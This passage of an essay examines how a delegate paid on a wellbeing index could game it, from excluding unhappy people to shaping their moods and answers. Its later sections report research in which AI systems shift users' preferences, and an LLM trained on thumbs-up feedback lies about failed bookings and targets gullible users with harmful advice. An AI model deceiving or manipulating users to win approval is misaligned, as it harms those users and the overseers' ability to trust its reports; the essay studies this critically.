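If the result is still poor, the government can adopt another index and call it an improvement. Frey and Gallus mention several alternatives, including brain scans, blood pressure and the share of the day people spend in a bad mood. The government could also delete or invent answers. An auditor would struggle to prove this, because a satisfaction score, unlike a factory's reported output, can't be checked against a separate fact.

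Frey and Gallus (2013), in *Political economy of happiness*, add that a government could hold the happiness survey in spring or on Valentine's Day, or avoid asking about politics first, since that tends to lower the scores. They also note that a government could respond honestly, for instance by reducing unemployment.

Citizens have their own reasons to distort the index. A left-wing voter under a right-wing government can report less satisfaction than she feels to make the government look bad, and the government's supporters can report more than they feel to make it look good. If 30 percent of people understate their satisfaction by a point and 20 percent overstate it by a point, the mean falls by 0.1 points, which is ten times the sampling error in Britain's large survey. Frey and Gallus say nobody can predict which side would have the larger effect.

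One answer among 300,000 changes the index very little, so few people would lie to influence it. But people might still lie to express a view, which is also why many people vote. If they did, a delegate paid on the index would have a reason to keep its opponents out of the sample, as well as people who are truly unhappy.

Frey and Gallus acknowledge that little research exists on how far governments manipulate their data. Their evidence comes from other statistics, such as Argentina's inflation rate, which the government put at 9.7 percent when it was reportedly close to 24 percent. This makes manipulation of a happiness index likely but does not show that every such index would become useless. They also assume that voters judge the government mainly by this one number, and no country's voters do that. They recommend publishing many indicators instead of one.

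### Schools that chose who took the test

The best evidence on what happens when officials can influence who is counted comes from schools. From the 1996–97 school year, Florida judged its schools by a new test but left out the scores of pupils in most disability categories. *Accountability, Ability and Disability* (Figlio and Getzler, 2002) followed pupils in six large counties to see whether schools began to put more of them in those categories.

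The share of pupils with an exempt disability rose from 7.3 percent in 1991–92 to 10.8 percent in 1998–99. Figlio and Getzler's simplest estimate is that testing raised a pupil's chance of having such a label by 5.6 percentage points, but this ignores that the share was already rising. After they allowed for earlier trends, the increase was about 1 point for better-off pupils and nearly 5 points for pupils poor enough to qualify for free lunches.

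The timing of the new labels is stronger evidence than these totals, which depend heavily on how one estimates the trend. Fourth grade was the first year the test counted for schools. Among poor pupils without a disability label in third grade, the share who had a label that exempted them a year later rose from 3.3 to 3.8 percent after testing began. The equivalent shares for the other early grades hardly changed.

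Schools could also suspend weak pupils on the day of the test. David Figlio studied 41,803 incidents for which Florida schools had suspended two pupils. According to Education Week's *Suspensions Kept Fla. Low Scorers Out of Tests, Study Says* (2006), schools punished low-performing pupils more harshly all year, but the gap grew substantially during the testing period. A state spokeswoman replied that this would no longer help schools, because since 2002 Florida had rewarded improvement instead of overall performance. But a school could still gain by keeping out the pupils it expected to improve least.

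Texas rated each school by its weakest result in any subject for any of four groups of pupils, much like the worst-score rule for a composite index. Julie Cullen and Randall Reback found that schools exempted more pupils from testing when doing so could improve their rating, but the two researchers described the manipulation as moderate.

Exempting pupils from the count harmed them. Education Next's *When Does Accountability Work?*, by David Deming and three colleagues, compares year groups in the same Texas schools as the pass rates needed for each rating rose. In schools with a chance of the second-highest rating, weak pupils were 2.4 percentage points more likely to receive a new special-education label, on a base of 2 percent. These pupils then took easier courses. Weak pupils in such year groups earned on average $748 a year less at age 25.

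Pressure had the opposite effect in schools at risk of the lowest rating, where weak pupils became more likely to finish college and earned about $300 a year more. Deming and colleagues attribute this to size, since these schools had about twice as many pupils in a year group and far more who were failing. They could not escape the rating by relabelling a few pupils, so they had to teach better. A delegate is likewise more tempted to remove people when a few unhappy people lower the average than when dissatisfaction is widespread.

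Some Texas high schools seem to have lost weak pupils altogether. Vasquez Heilig and Darling-Hammond (2008), in *Accountability Texas-style*, found that scores on the tenth-grade test rose where more pupils had repeated ninth grade or disappeared from school. The state's dropout count missed some of these losses because it excluded pupils who left because of pregnancy or prison, and those who said they would take an equivalency exam, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *School ratings rise as graduation rates fall* (2008), a summary of research on 271,000 pupils in one large district. The link between scores and missing pupils is a correlation, so some of the pupils might have left anyway.

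### Surgeons and job trainers

New York began publishing each hospital's death rate after heart bypass surgery at the end of 1990, and each surgeon's in 1992. Pennsylvania followed that year. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but surgeons know things about a patient that no database records. In one survey, 63 percent of heart surgeons said the reports had led them to accept only healthier patients.

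Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, compared elderly patients in the two states with those elsewhere between 1987 and 1994. They measured illness by how much hospital care a patient had needed in the previous year. On this measure, bypass patients in the two states became about 4 to 5 percent less ill relative to those in other states.

A surgeon can lower the death rate among bypass patients by refusing those most likely to die. Earlier studies had credited New York's reports with reducing this rate. To account for patient selection, Dranove and colleagues also looked at everyone admitted to hospital with a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery. Heart attacks are emergencies, so surgeons could not choose who was in this group.

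The healthier heart-attack patients had more bypass operations and benefited slightly. More of the sickest went to teaching hospitals, but patients who had been in hospital the year before still did worse overall. Their chance of returning with heart failure within a year rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4 percent. The effect on their death rate was unclear. A study that counted only bypass patients would have missed the harm to patients whom surgeons turned down.

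In job training, selection seems to have done less damage. Under a 1982 American law, local training centres earned rewards when their trainees found work and received good wages, so a centre could do well by accepting people who would have found jobs anyway, a practice known as cream skimming. Barnow and Smith (2004) reviewed the evidence in *Performance Management of U.S. Job Training Programs* and concluded that the rewards did encourage it. At one centre, however, caseworkers favoured the applicants hardest to employ, perhaps because they wanted to help them.

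Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2002), in *The Performance of Performance Standards*, found that cream skimming had little effect on the training's overall benefit. In later work, Heckman and colleagues found signs of a small gain. This can happen if people who are easy to place benefit from training at least as much as those who are not. But someone who most needed a job could still lose a place to someone who would have found one anyway. A delegate that expels people does more harm than a centre that rejects them, because the people expelled lose much more than a training course.

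### Bhutan

Bhutan, the country best known for making happiness a national goal, lost roughly a sixth of its population around 1990. Its king had promoted "Gross National Happiness" since the 1970s. Most of those who left were Lhotshampa, Nepali-speaking people from the south whose families had often farmed there for generations.

Bhutan's 1985 citizenship law made many people's status depend on proof that they or their parents had lived in the country in 1958. In 1988 officials began a census in the south and classed many residents as foreigners. The government also required everyone to wear northern dress in public and ended the teaching of Nepali in schools. After large protests in 1990, security forces made mass arrests, and Amnesty International reported torture. By the mid-1990s about 90,000 people were living in refugee camps in Nepal. From 2007 other countries, mainly the United States,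 took in more than 100,000 refugees from the camps.

The government says that many of these people were illegal immigrants, others were violent opponents of the state, and most of the citizens among them left by choice. Many refugees said that officials had forced them to sign "voluntary migration" forms. In 2003 a joint team of Bhutanese and Nepali officials published its findings on one camp, classing about 70 percent of the residents as voluntary emigrants and only about 2.5 percent as Bhutanese whom the state had forcibly evicted. Human Rights Watch and other organisations called the process deeply flawed.

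No known evidence suggests that anyone expelled the Lhotshampa to raise a happiness score. Bhutan had no such score at the time, since its first nationwide happiness survey took place around 2008. Historians usually attribute the expulsions to the northern elite's fear of losing political control to a growing Nepali-speaking population. Neighbouring Sikkim, where people of Nepali descent had become the majority, had lost its monarchy and joined India in 1975.

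The case is still relevant to index design. A government that spoke sincerely about happiness could drive out a large minority. The survey it later introduced covered only the people who remained, so anyone who judged the government by it would learn nothing about the refugees.

### A fixed roll

The simplest protection against removal is a fixed roll, a list of everyone who lived in the territory on a chosen date. The index is the sum of their scores divided by the number of people on the list. Those who have died or left score zero, the bottom of the scale, so the delegate can never raise the index by losing someone. In the opening example, removing the ten unhappy people would now lower the index from 7.05 to 6.75.

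The heart-attack patients in Dranove and colleagues' study were a roll of this kind, and a school system could do the same by counting every absent pupil as a failure. The No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 went some way towards this by making American schools include pupils with disabilities. Figlio and Getzler predicted that schools would then look for "ringers", able pupils with mild dyslexia who could be labelled as disabled. Pupils with disabilities had to reach a target as a group, so adding abler pupils to the group could help a school. A delegate who can't drop people from a roll can still move them between groups.

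About 1 percent of Britain's population dies each year, and these ordinary deaths would lower an index of 7.5 by 0.075 points, far more than most policies could raise it. Designers could use life tables to set the expected number of deaths in advance. If they expected 1,000 deaths and 1,200 people died, the delegate would lose pay only for the extra 200. The delegate would also gain by helping people live longer.

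Emigration is harder to deal with. If the index counts everyone who leaves as zero, a delegate does better by keeping a miserable woman at 2 than by letting her move to a country where she would be at 8. The rule deters expulsion, but it also gives the delegate a reason to close the border, which would weaken the freedom to leave that might otherwise restrain the delegate.

Designers could instead keep counting emigrants at the last score they gave. The index would then stay at 7.05 if the ten left, so the delegate would have no reason to expel them or hold them back. But the delegate would gain by expelling people whose lives it expected to get worse, such as patients in the early stages of dementia.

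Or interviewers could keep surveying emigrants abroad. If the ten settled elsewhere and rated their lives at 6, the index would rise to 7.35. The delegate would be rewarded for another country's work, but it would have less reason to stop people from leaving and would lose if it sent them somewhere worse.

An alternative is to score expelled people at zero and follow those who chose to go, but somebody would then have to decide which departures were voluntary. Bhutan's forms show that a signature proves little, so interviewers would have to ask the emigrants themselves, somewhere the delegate can't reach them.

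### Sampling, births and migrants

A complete roll is of little use if the delegate can choose which people on it to interview. An independent body should draw the sample, send everybody the same number of reminders and publish its rules for discarding answers before it sees any. It would also need to reach people household surveys miss, such as prisoners.

Even an independent survey misses people who refuse to answer. In 2023 the response rate for Britain's Labour Force Survey, which supplies part of the sample for the official wellbeing figures, fell to about 17 percent. If those who answered averaged 7.5 on a scale of 0 to 10 and nothing were known about the rest, the true mean could be anywhere between 1.3 and 9.6. Statisticians narrow this range by giving more weight to respondents from groups that answer least, but unhappy people may still be less likely to respond than happier people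 of the same age and income.

Designers could give a score of zero to everyone who does not answer, as they would to anyone who had left. This would give the delegate a reason to help interviewers reach people who are isolated or ill, but also a reason to punish people who refuse to answer. People who felt threatened might not answer honestly.

A roll also goes out of date as children are born and migrants arrive. If newcomers join with their current scores, the delegate again gains by keeping unhappy ones out. One solution is to pay only for changes in a person's score after they join. In the example, twenty migrants who arrive at 3.0 would not affect the delegate's pay at first, but would add 40 points if they later rose to 5.0.

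A delegate could exploit this rule by making migrants' first months miserable, so that their scores had further to rise. The delegate could also favour people who had just been bereaved or divorced, since many would recover without help. Designers could reduce both problems by replacing each migrant's own starting score with the typical first score of similar migrants in other countries.

Children have no earlier score to compare with. They could join the roll when they are old enough to answer, and their first score could be compared with the average for previous children of that age. A birth would then not change the delegate's pay when it happened, so the delegate would have little reason to press anyone to have more or fewer children. But a child's life before joining the roll would count only through its effect on the first answer, so the delegate could neglect childhood illnesses that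 have no lasting effect.

The roll would also need protection, because a delegate that decides who is a citizen can remove people before anyone compiles it, as Bhutan's officials did when they reclassified southern families in 1988. The roll should cover all residents, whether or not they are citizens. Whoever offers the stake should complete the roll first and keep copies outside the territory.

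## Raising a wellbeing index by changing what people want, feel or report

A fixed roll stops a delegate from gaining when unhappy people leave, but the delegate can still change the people who stay. Suppose a woman rates her life at 6 and would rate it at 7 if her flat were not damp. The delegate could repair the flat. It could also persuade her that every flat is damp, give her a drug that lifts her mood, or arrange for the interviewer to call the day after her daughter's wedding. Any of these might produce a 7, and the index would not show which one the delegate had used.

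Persuading her to hope for less may leave her truly content. The drug changes how she feels but not her hopes or her flat, and the well-timed call changes only the answer she gives.

### People who stop wanting what they cannot have

In a fable by La Fontaine, a starving fox cannot reach some ripe grapes and decides that they are too green to eat. Elster (1983), in *Sour Grapes*, uses the fox to question the utilitarian idea that policy should satisfy people's wants. Keeping the grapes from the fox would deprive him of nothing he wants, but he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them. Elster calls such wants adaptive preferences. He argues that if people could adapt to anything, every policy would satisfy them, so a government could not use their satisfaction to choose between policies.

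Elster objects to the process that changes the fox's mind. His objection does not rely on any view of what is good for the fox, as LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains. The process is unconscious and relieves the pain of wanting something out of reach. A footballer who loses a leg and decides to take up swimming has also adapted his wants to his situation, but he did so deliberately and knows what he gave up.

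Amartya Sen worries about deprivation that people learn to accept. He cites a 1944 survey in Singur, near Calcutta, taken a year after the Bengal famine began. In it, 48.5 percent of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5 percent of widows did, even though the widows were generally worse off. Sen thinks the widows had learned to expect little. We can't tell from the survey whether they felt well or thought it improper to complain to an interviewer, and a delegate could exploit either to raise a wellbeing index.

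Breakey says in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* that few writers would disregard adaptive preferences entirely. One reason is that everybody's circumstances shape what they want, so a government that ignored all such wants would have few left to satisfy.

People adapt to misfortune, but often only partly. A 1978 study compared 22 lottery winners with 29 people paralysed in accidents. The paralysed group rated their present happiness at 2.96 on a scale from 0 to 5, against 3.82 for a comparison group, though many writers cite the study as proof that people get used to anything. Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee later followed British people who became disabled and estimated that they recovered 30 to 50 percent of the wellbeing they had lost. Richard Lucas also analysed long-running surveys and found almost no recovery.

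Unemployment is harder to get used to than most other events. Andrew Clark and Yannis Georgellis found that British people's life satisfaction returned to its old level after a divorce or the death of a spouse, but stayed low while they were out of work. In 15 years of German data, people who found new jobs were still less satisfied, on average, than before they lost their old ones.

The evidence on whether people get used to changes in income is mixed. Rafael Di Tella and two colleagues found that, in the four years after a rise in income, Germans lost about 65 percent of the happiness it had brought. The Swedish lottery winners, however, were still more satisfied over a decade after their win. Studies in Germany find little sign that people get used to being poor.

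Adaptation affects which problems a delegate will try to prevent. Suppose an injury and lasting unemployment each lower a person's satisfaction by 1 point, but half of the loss from the injury disappears after a year. Over ten years, the yearly losses add up to 5.5 points for the injury and 10 for unemployment, so a delegate paid on the index would spend almost twice as much to prevent unemployment. This is reasonable if the injured person has found other things to enjoy, but less so if she has given up hoping for treatment that the delegate could provide.

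A delegate might also try to lower people's hopes by hiding how others live. Researchers have studied the effect of such hiding in East Germany, where most people could receive West German television but those around Dresden could not. Walter Hyll and Lutz Schneider found that, where Western channels were available, people who watched more television had higher material aspirations. But Holger Kern and Jens Hainmueller found that access to these channels made East Germans more satisfied with life in their own country, perhaps because the programmes were entertaining. Censorship may therefore lower people's hopes without raising the index.

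### Drugs, electrodes and embryos

The delegate could instead act on mood directly. In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932), the government keeps citizens cheerful and obedient with a drug called soma. The philosopher David Pearce is much more favourable to the idea, and in *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995) he proposes using drugs and genetic engineering to abolish suffering.

A hedonist thinks that only pleasure makes a life go well and only pain makes it go badly, so she has no reason to mind that a pleasure comes from a pill. She cannot object, as Nozick did to the experience machine, that users lose contact with reality. If the pill is safe and makes people feel wonderful for life, she should welcome it.

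A hedonist can still object when the treatment doesn't deliver pleasure. In the 1950s, James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would press a lever again and again to stimulate parts of their own brains. In 1986, doctors described a woman with an electrode implanted for chronic pain who stimulated herself all day, neglected her family and developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Morten Kringelbach suspect that such electrodes often make people want more stimulation without giving them much pleasure. If a patient like this said she was satisfied, a hedonist would distrust her report.

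The hedonist should also count later suffering. In 2019, doctors described a Scottish woman, Jo Cameron, whose rare mutation leaves her with very little pain or anxiety. She is cheerful, but has sometimes noticed a burn only when she smelled her flesh burning. A population that felt this little pain or anxiety might be slow to escape a fire or resist a bad ruler. People who relied on the delegate for their drug would also suffer if it stopped the supply.

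The utilitarian philosopher J. J. C. Smart discussed people who spend their days enjoying pleasure from an electrode in the brain. He suggested that we hesitate to call them happy because calling somebody happy partly expresses our own approval of living that way. This explains the hesitation without showing that their lives go badly, so a consistent hedonist can disregard the hesitation.

A ban on changing moods would also do harm, because a drug is the best treatment for some people with depression. These patients want to feel different and can stop taking the drug. But a stake tied to a wellbeing index would pay the delegate just as much for drugging people who had never asked for it.

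Genetic selection affects people who cannot be asked beforehand. Genes account for roughly a third of the differences in life satisfaction, according to twin studies, and Pearce wants parents to choose embryos likely to have a cheerful temperament. A delegate would gain by encouraging such selection if the rule compared each child's first answer with those of earlier children. A hedonist could approve of the happier children, but someone who also values independence would want to know what else the delegate was selecting for, since contented people may be easier to govern.

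### Question order, wording and scales

Small changes to a questionnaire can change people's answers without changing their lives or moods. In 1988, Fritz Strack and two colleagues asked American students how happy they were and how often they went on dates. The two answers were almost unrelated when the happiness question came first, with a correlation of −0.12, but the correlation was 0.66 when the dating question came first. The students apparently judged their lives by what they had just been thinking about.

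Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked German adults how successful they had been in life, on an eleven-point scale with the same words at each end. When the numbers ran from 0 to 10, 34 percent chose the midpoint or lower. When they ran from −5 to 5, only 13 percent did, probably because respondents took a negative number to mean failure.

The economist Angus Deaton found that Americans in a large national Gallup survey rated their lives lower when they had just been asked about politics. When Gallup dropped the political questions for a random half of respondents, that half rated their lives about 0.6 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10. This difference is three times the fall in British life satisfaction since 2019. Gallup later removed most of the effect by putting a question about personal life between the two topics.

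Ulrich Schimmack and Shigehiro Oishi reviewed experiments on question order and found that its effects were usually small. But a delegate can test hundreds of versions of a questionnaire and keep the one that produces the highest wellbeing scores.

Writing the questions, their order and the interview method into the terms of the stake can prevent much of this. The method matters because British respondents report higher wellbeing by telephone than face to face. If the questionnaire has to change, the survey office can give the old and new versions to random halves of the sample for a year and subtract the difference.

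A delegate can also influence answers without changing the questionnaire. Car dealers whose bonuses depend on customer surveys have told buyers that anything below top marks counts as a failure. A delegate could similarly tell residents that their town will lose its clinic if scores are low. It could also, as Frey and Gallus suggest, use the news media to make the economy look better than it is.

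Drawing on research of this kind, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue more broadly in *Constructive Alignment* that people often form a preference while answering a question about it, so asking influences them. If so, there may be no uninfluenced answer for a better survey to recover.

### A delegate that shapes its own judges

An AI system that people talk to every day could combine all these methods and adjust them to each person. Researchers first noticed the problem in recommender systems, which choose the videos or posts users see and usually score well when users click.

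Some tastes are easier to serve than others, perhaps because more videos cater to them. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, argue that a recommender system that plans ahead gains by moving users towards the easier tastes. In their simulation, a system trained for long-term engagement moved the tastes of a varied group of users towards a single point. A system that considered only the next click did the same, but less strongly.

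Carroll and colleagues propose penalising a recommender system for moving people away from the tastes they would have developed without it. They estimate those tastes by simulating a system that shows items at random. If a user values a video at 9 with the tastes she has acquired, but would have valued it at 3 with her "natural" ones, the video adds 6 to the penalty. In tests, all on simulated users, penalised systems left tastes closer to their natural course and still held users' interest. Carroll and colleagues noted that nobody had yet measured how much harmful influence of this kind occurs in practice.

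Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put the problem in general terms. A system that tries to satisfy people at every moment maximises

R(a₁; θ₁) + R(a₂; θ₂) + … + R(aₙ; θₙ).

Here aₜ is what the system does in period t, and θₜ is the person's state in that period, including their wants, beliefs and emotions. R is how the person in that state values what the system does. The system's actions affect θ, so it can raise the total by changing the person.

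In their example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. He values seeing the first one at −100, but seeing it makhim value each further one at 100. If leaving him alone is worth 0, showing him one per period gains nothing over two periods and 100 over three, so any system that plans at least three periods ahead will change his preferences.

A stake in each year's average life satisfaction has the same form, because each year's answers reflect what people want and how they judge their lives at that time. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a broad class of such cases, a system that plans far enough ahead always does better by changing the person, provided the changed person is easier to satisfy in the long run. A long horizon, which gives Olson's bandit a reason to protect his taxpayers, therefore gives this delegate more time to gain from changing people.

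Making the system optimize only for immediate results does not solve the problem. A misleading headline gets a click now but loses the user's trust later, so only a system that takes later results into account has a reason to avoid it.

### From thumbs-up to flattery

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a language model learns when users judge its answers. The researchers took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developers had already trained to be safe, and had other language models play the users. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained Llama towards answers that got a thumbs-up and away from those that got a thumbs-down.

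The model learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. In conversations about therapy, it encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence. When a booking tool failed, it told users the booking had succeeded. In one version, only 2 percent of the therapy users were gullible enough to reward harmful advice. The model learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character, gave them harmful advice and treated nearly everyone else properly.

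The researchers tried to prevent this by adding safety examples to the training data, but the harm remained even when these made up three quarters of the data. They also had another model remove harmful conversations before training. The trained model then stopped lying about bookings but began talking users out of booking. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

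These simulated users were more extreme than most real ones, and the model is tiny by current standards. But something similar happened in public in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, within days of its release because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger. OpenAI said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

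Experiments show how flattery could make a wellbeing index misleading. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people either discussed a personal conflict live with an AI system or read a hypothetical chat about one. When the system took their side, they were less willing to repair the conflict than when it did not, by 10 percent in the live chats and 28 percent in the hypothetical ones. They still rated the flattering answers as better and were keener to use that system again.

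*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed people over several weeks. Flattering systems made them feel good during the conversation, but their satisfaction with their real social lives fell. The researchers suggest that effortless understanding from a machine raises the standard by which people judge their friends. This is the reverse of adaptation, because people come to want more from their friends than friends can easily give.

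A delegate judged by a survey straight after each conversation would gain from flattering people, but it might lose from doing so if it were judged by their life satisfaction months later. Even the later survey would not catch a delegate that had permanently persuaded people to think well of their lives.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence of how persuasive current systems are. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages about it with an AI system or a human, and rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did. The AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

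The debaters did not catch up after about eight hours of coaching with the system that had beaten them. They matched it once the researchers slowed it to human speed and limited its messages to human length. Its advantage seems to come from the number of claims it makes, about 37 in a conversation compared with 12 when it was limited. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and people were very bad at noticing when a persuader's claims were false.

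In another experiment, professional fundraisers and an AI system asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to charity. The fundraisers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence.

Among people recontacted five to ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, the humans' effect was no longer detectable, and the donation effect had disappeared.

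Nobody has tested whether such conversations can change how people rate their own lives, which they know much better than they know policy. If one 14-minute conversation had the same lasting effect, a shift of 1.9 points out of 100, ratings would move by about 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 10. At CEP's price for a WELLBY, a year of that shift would be worth about £3,000 per person. A delegate that people consulted daily could also repeat the message before the effect faded.

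### Which wants should count

A rule against changing what people want would also forbid the delegate to educate them. Suppose a delegate opens the first school in a village. A girl who would have been content to marry at 16 learns about medicine and wants to become a doctor. The table shows how she would rate each life by what she wanted before the school opened and by what she wants afterward.

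| | Life without the school | Life with the school |
|---|---|---|
| By her earlier wants | 7 | 5 |
| By her later wants | 3 | 6 |

Suppose a woman reports a wellbeing of 7 without a school and 6 with one. A delegate paid according to her answers would not build the school, even though, once she had it, she would hate to go back to living without it.

If we judge by her earlier wants, the school is also a mistake. Carroll and colleagues show that this standard can leave a person worse off even when it favours change. In a case they adapt from Derek Parfit, a man called Derek has always wanted to be a poet but would dislike being one. A system that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however miserable he becomes. If a therapy client starts out with unhealthy habits of thought, the same standard favours reinforcing them.

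Given her later wants, the girl approves of the school, but she would approve of much else. If a cult recruited her instead and taught her to despise her old life, the numbers in the table could be exactly the same. Carroll and colleagues also describe Alice, who asks an AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Soothing her worries about her health is easier than keeping her on the diet, so the assistant does that instead. She ends up sincerely satisfied with her fast food and, given her later wants, approves of what the assistant did.

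The third standard is what she would have wanted if the delegate had done nothing, which is similar to the 2022 paper's natural tastes. It allows changes that come with growing up and rules out the cult. But it also rules out the school if the village has no other, because without it she would have kept her earlier wants. It would also have left Sen's widows with the low expectations they had learned from their lives.

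Carroll and colleagues consider a stricter rule, under which the system may act only if every version of the person would rate the result at least as high as doing nothing. The cult fails this test, but so does the school, because the girl, going by her earlier wants, would rate it lower than doing nothing. Kanwal and Tran object that under such a rule the system would probably do nothing in most real situations.

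A stricter kind of approval might separate the school from the cult. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) distinguishes between satisfying a want that a system has induced and flourishing by an informed commitment that the person endorses on reflection and can still revise. The girl can read about other ways of life, argue with her teacher and leave the school, while a cult usually prevents all three.

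This standard gets some cases wrong too. Parents teach a small boy to be kind long before he can weigh the reasons for it, and most people would call that a good upbringing even if he never reflects on it later. Kanwal and Tran accept that schools and families shape what children want, and would judge a change by whether the person endorses it afterward. The contented cult member would pass that test, so they would also limit manipulation directly. A delegate that supplies most of the information can also produce informed approval. Hackenburg's participants said they learned a lot from the AI system, whether or not its claims were true.

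*Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. Telling the two apart requires knowing how each change came about. *Moral Change or Noise* (2025) makes a similar point about people who give different answers to the same moral question at different times. An AI system should follow the new answer if the person has thought harder about the question, but not if they paid less attention.

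A survey score doesn't show this history, so designers would have to judge the delegate's methods separately. They could cancel its pay if it influenced people secretly, lied to them or stopped them from hearing other views, and require it to keep records of its conversations for outside inspectors. The inspectors would have to be people the delegate hadn't already persuaded. If everyone in the country consulted the same system every day, the inspectors might have to come from abroad.
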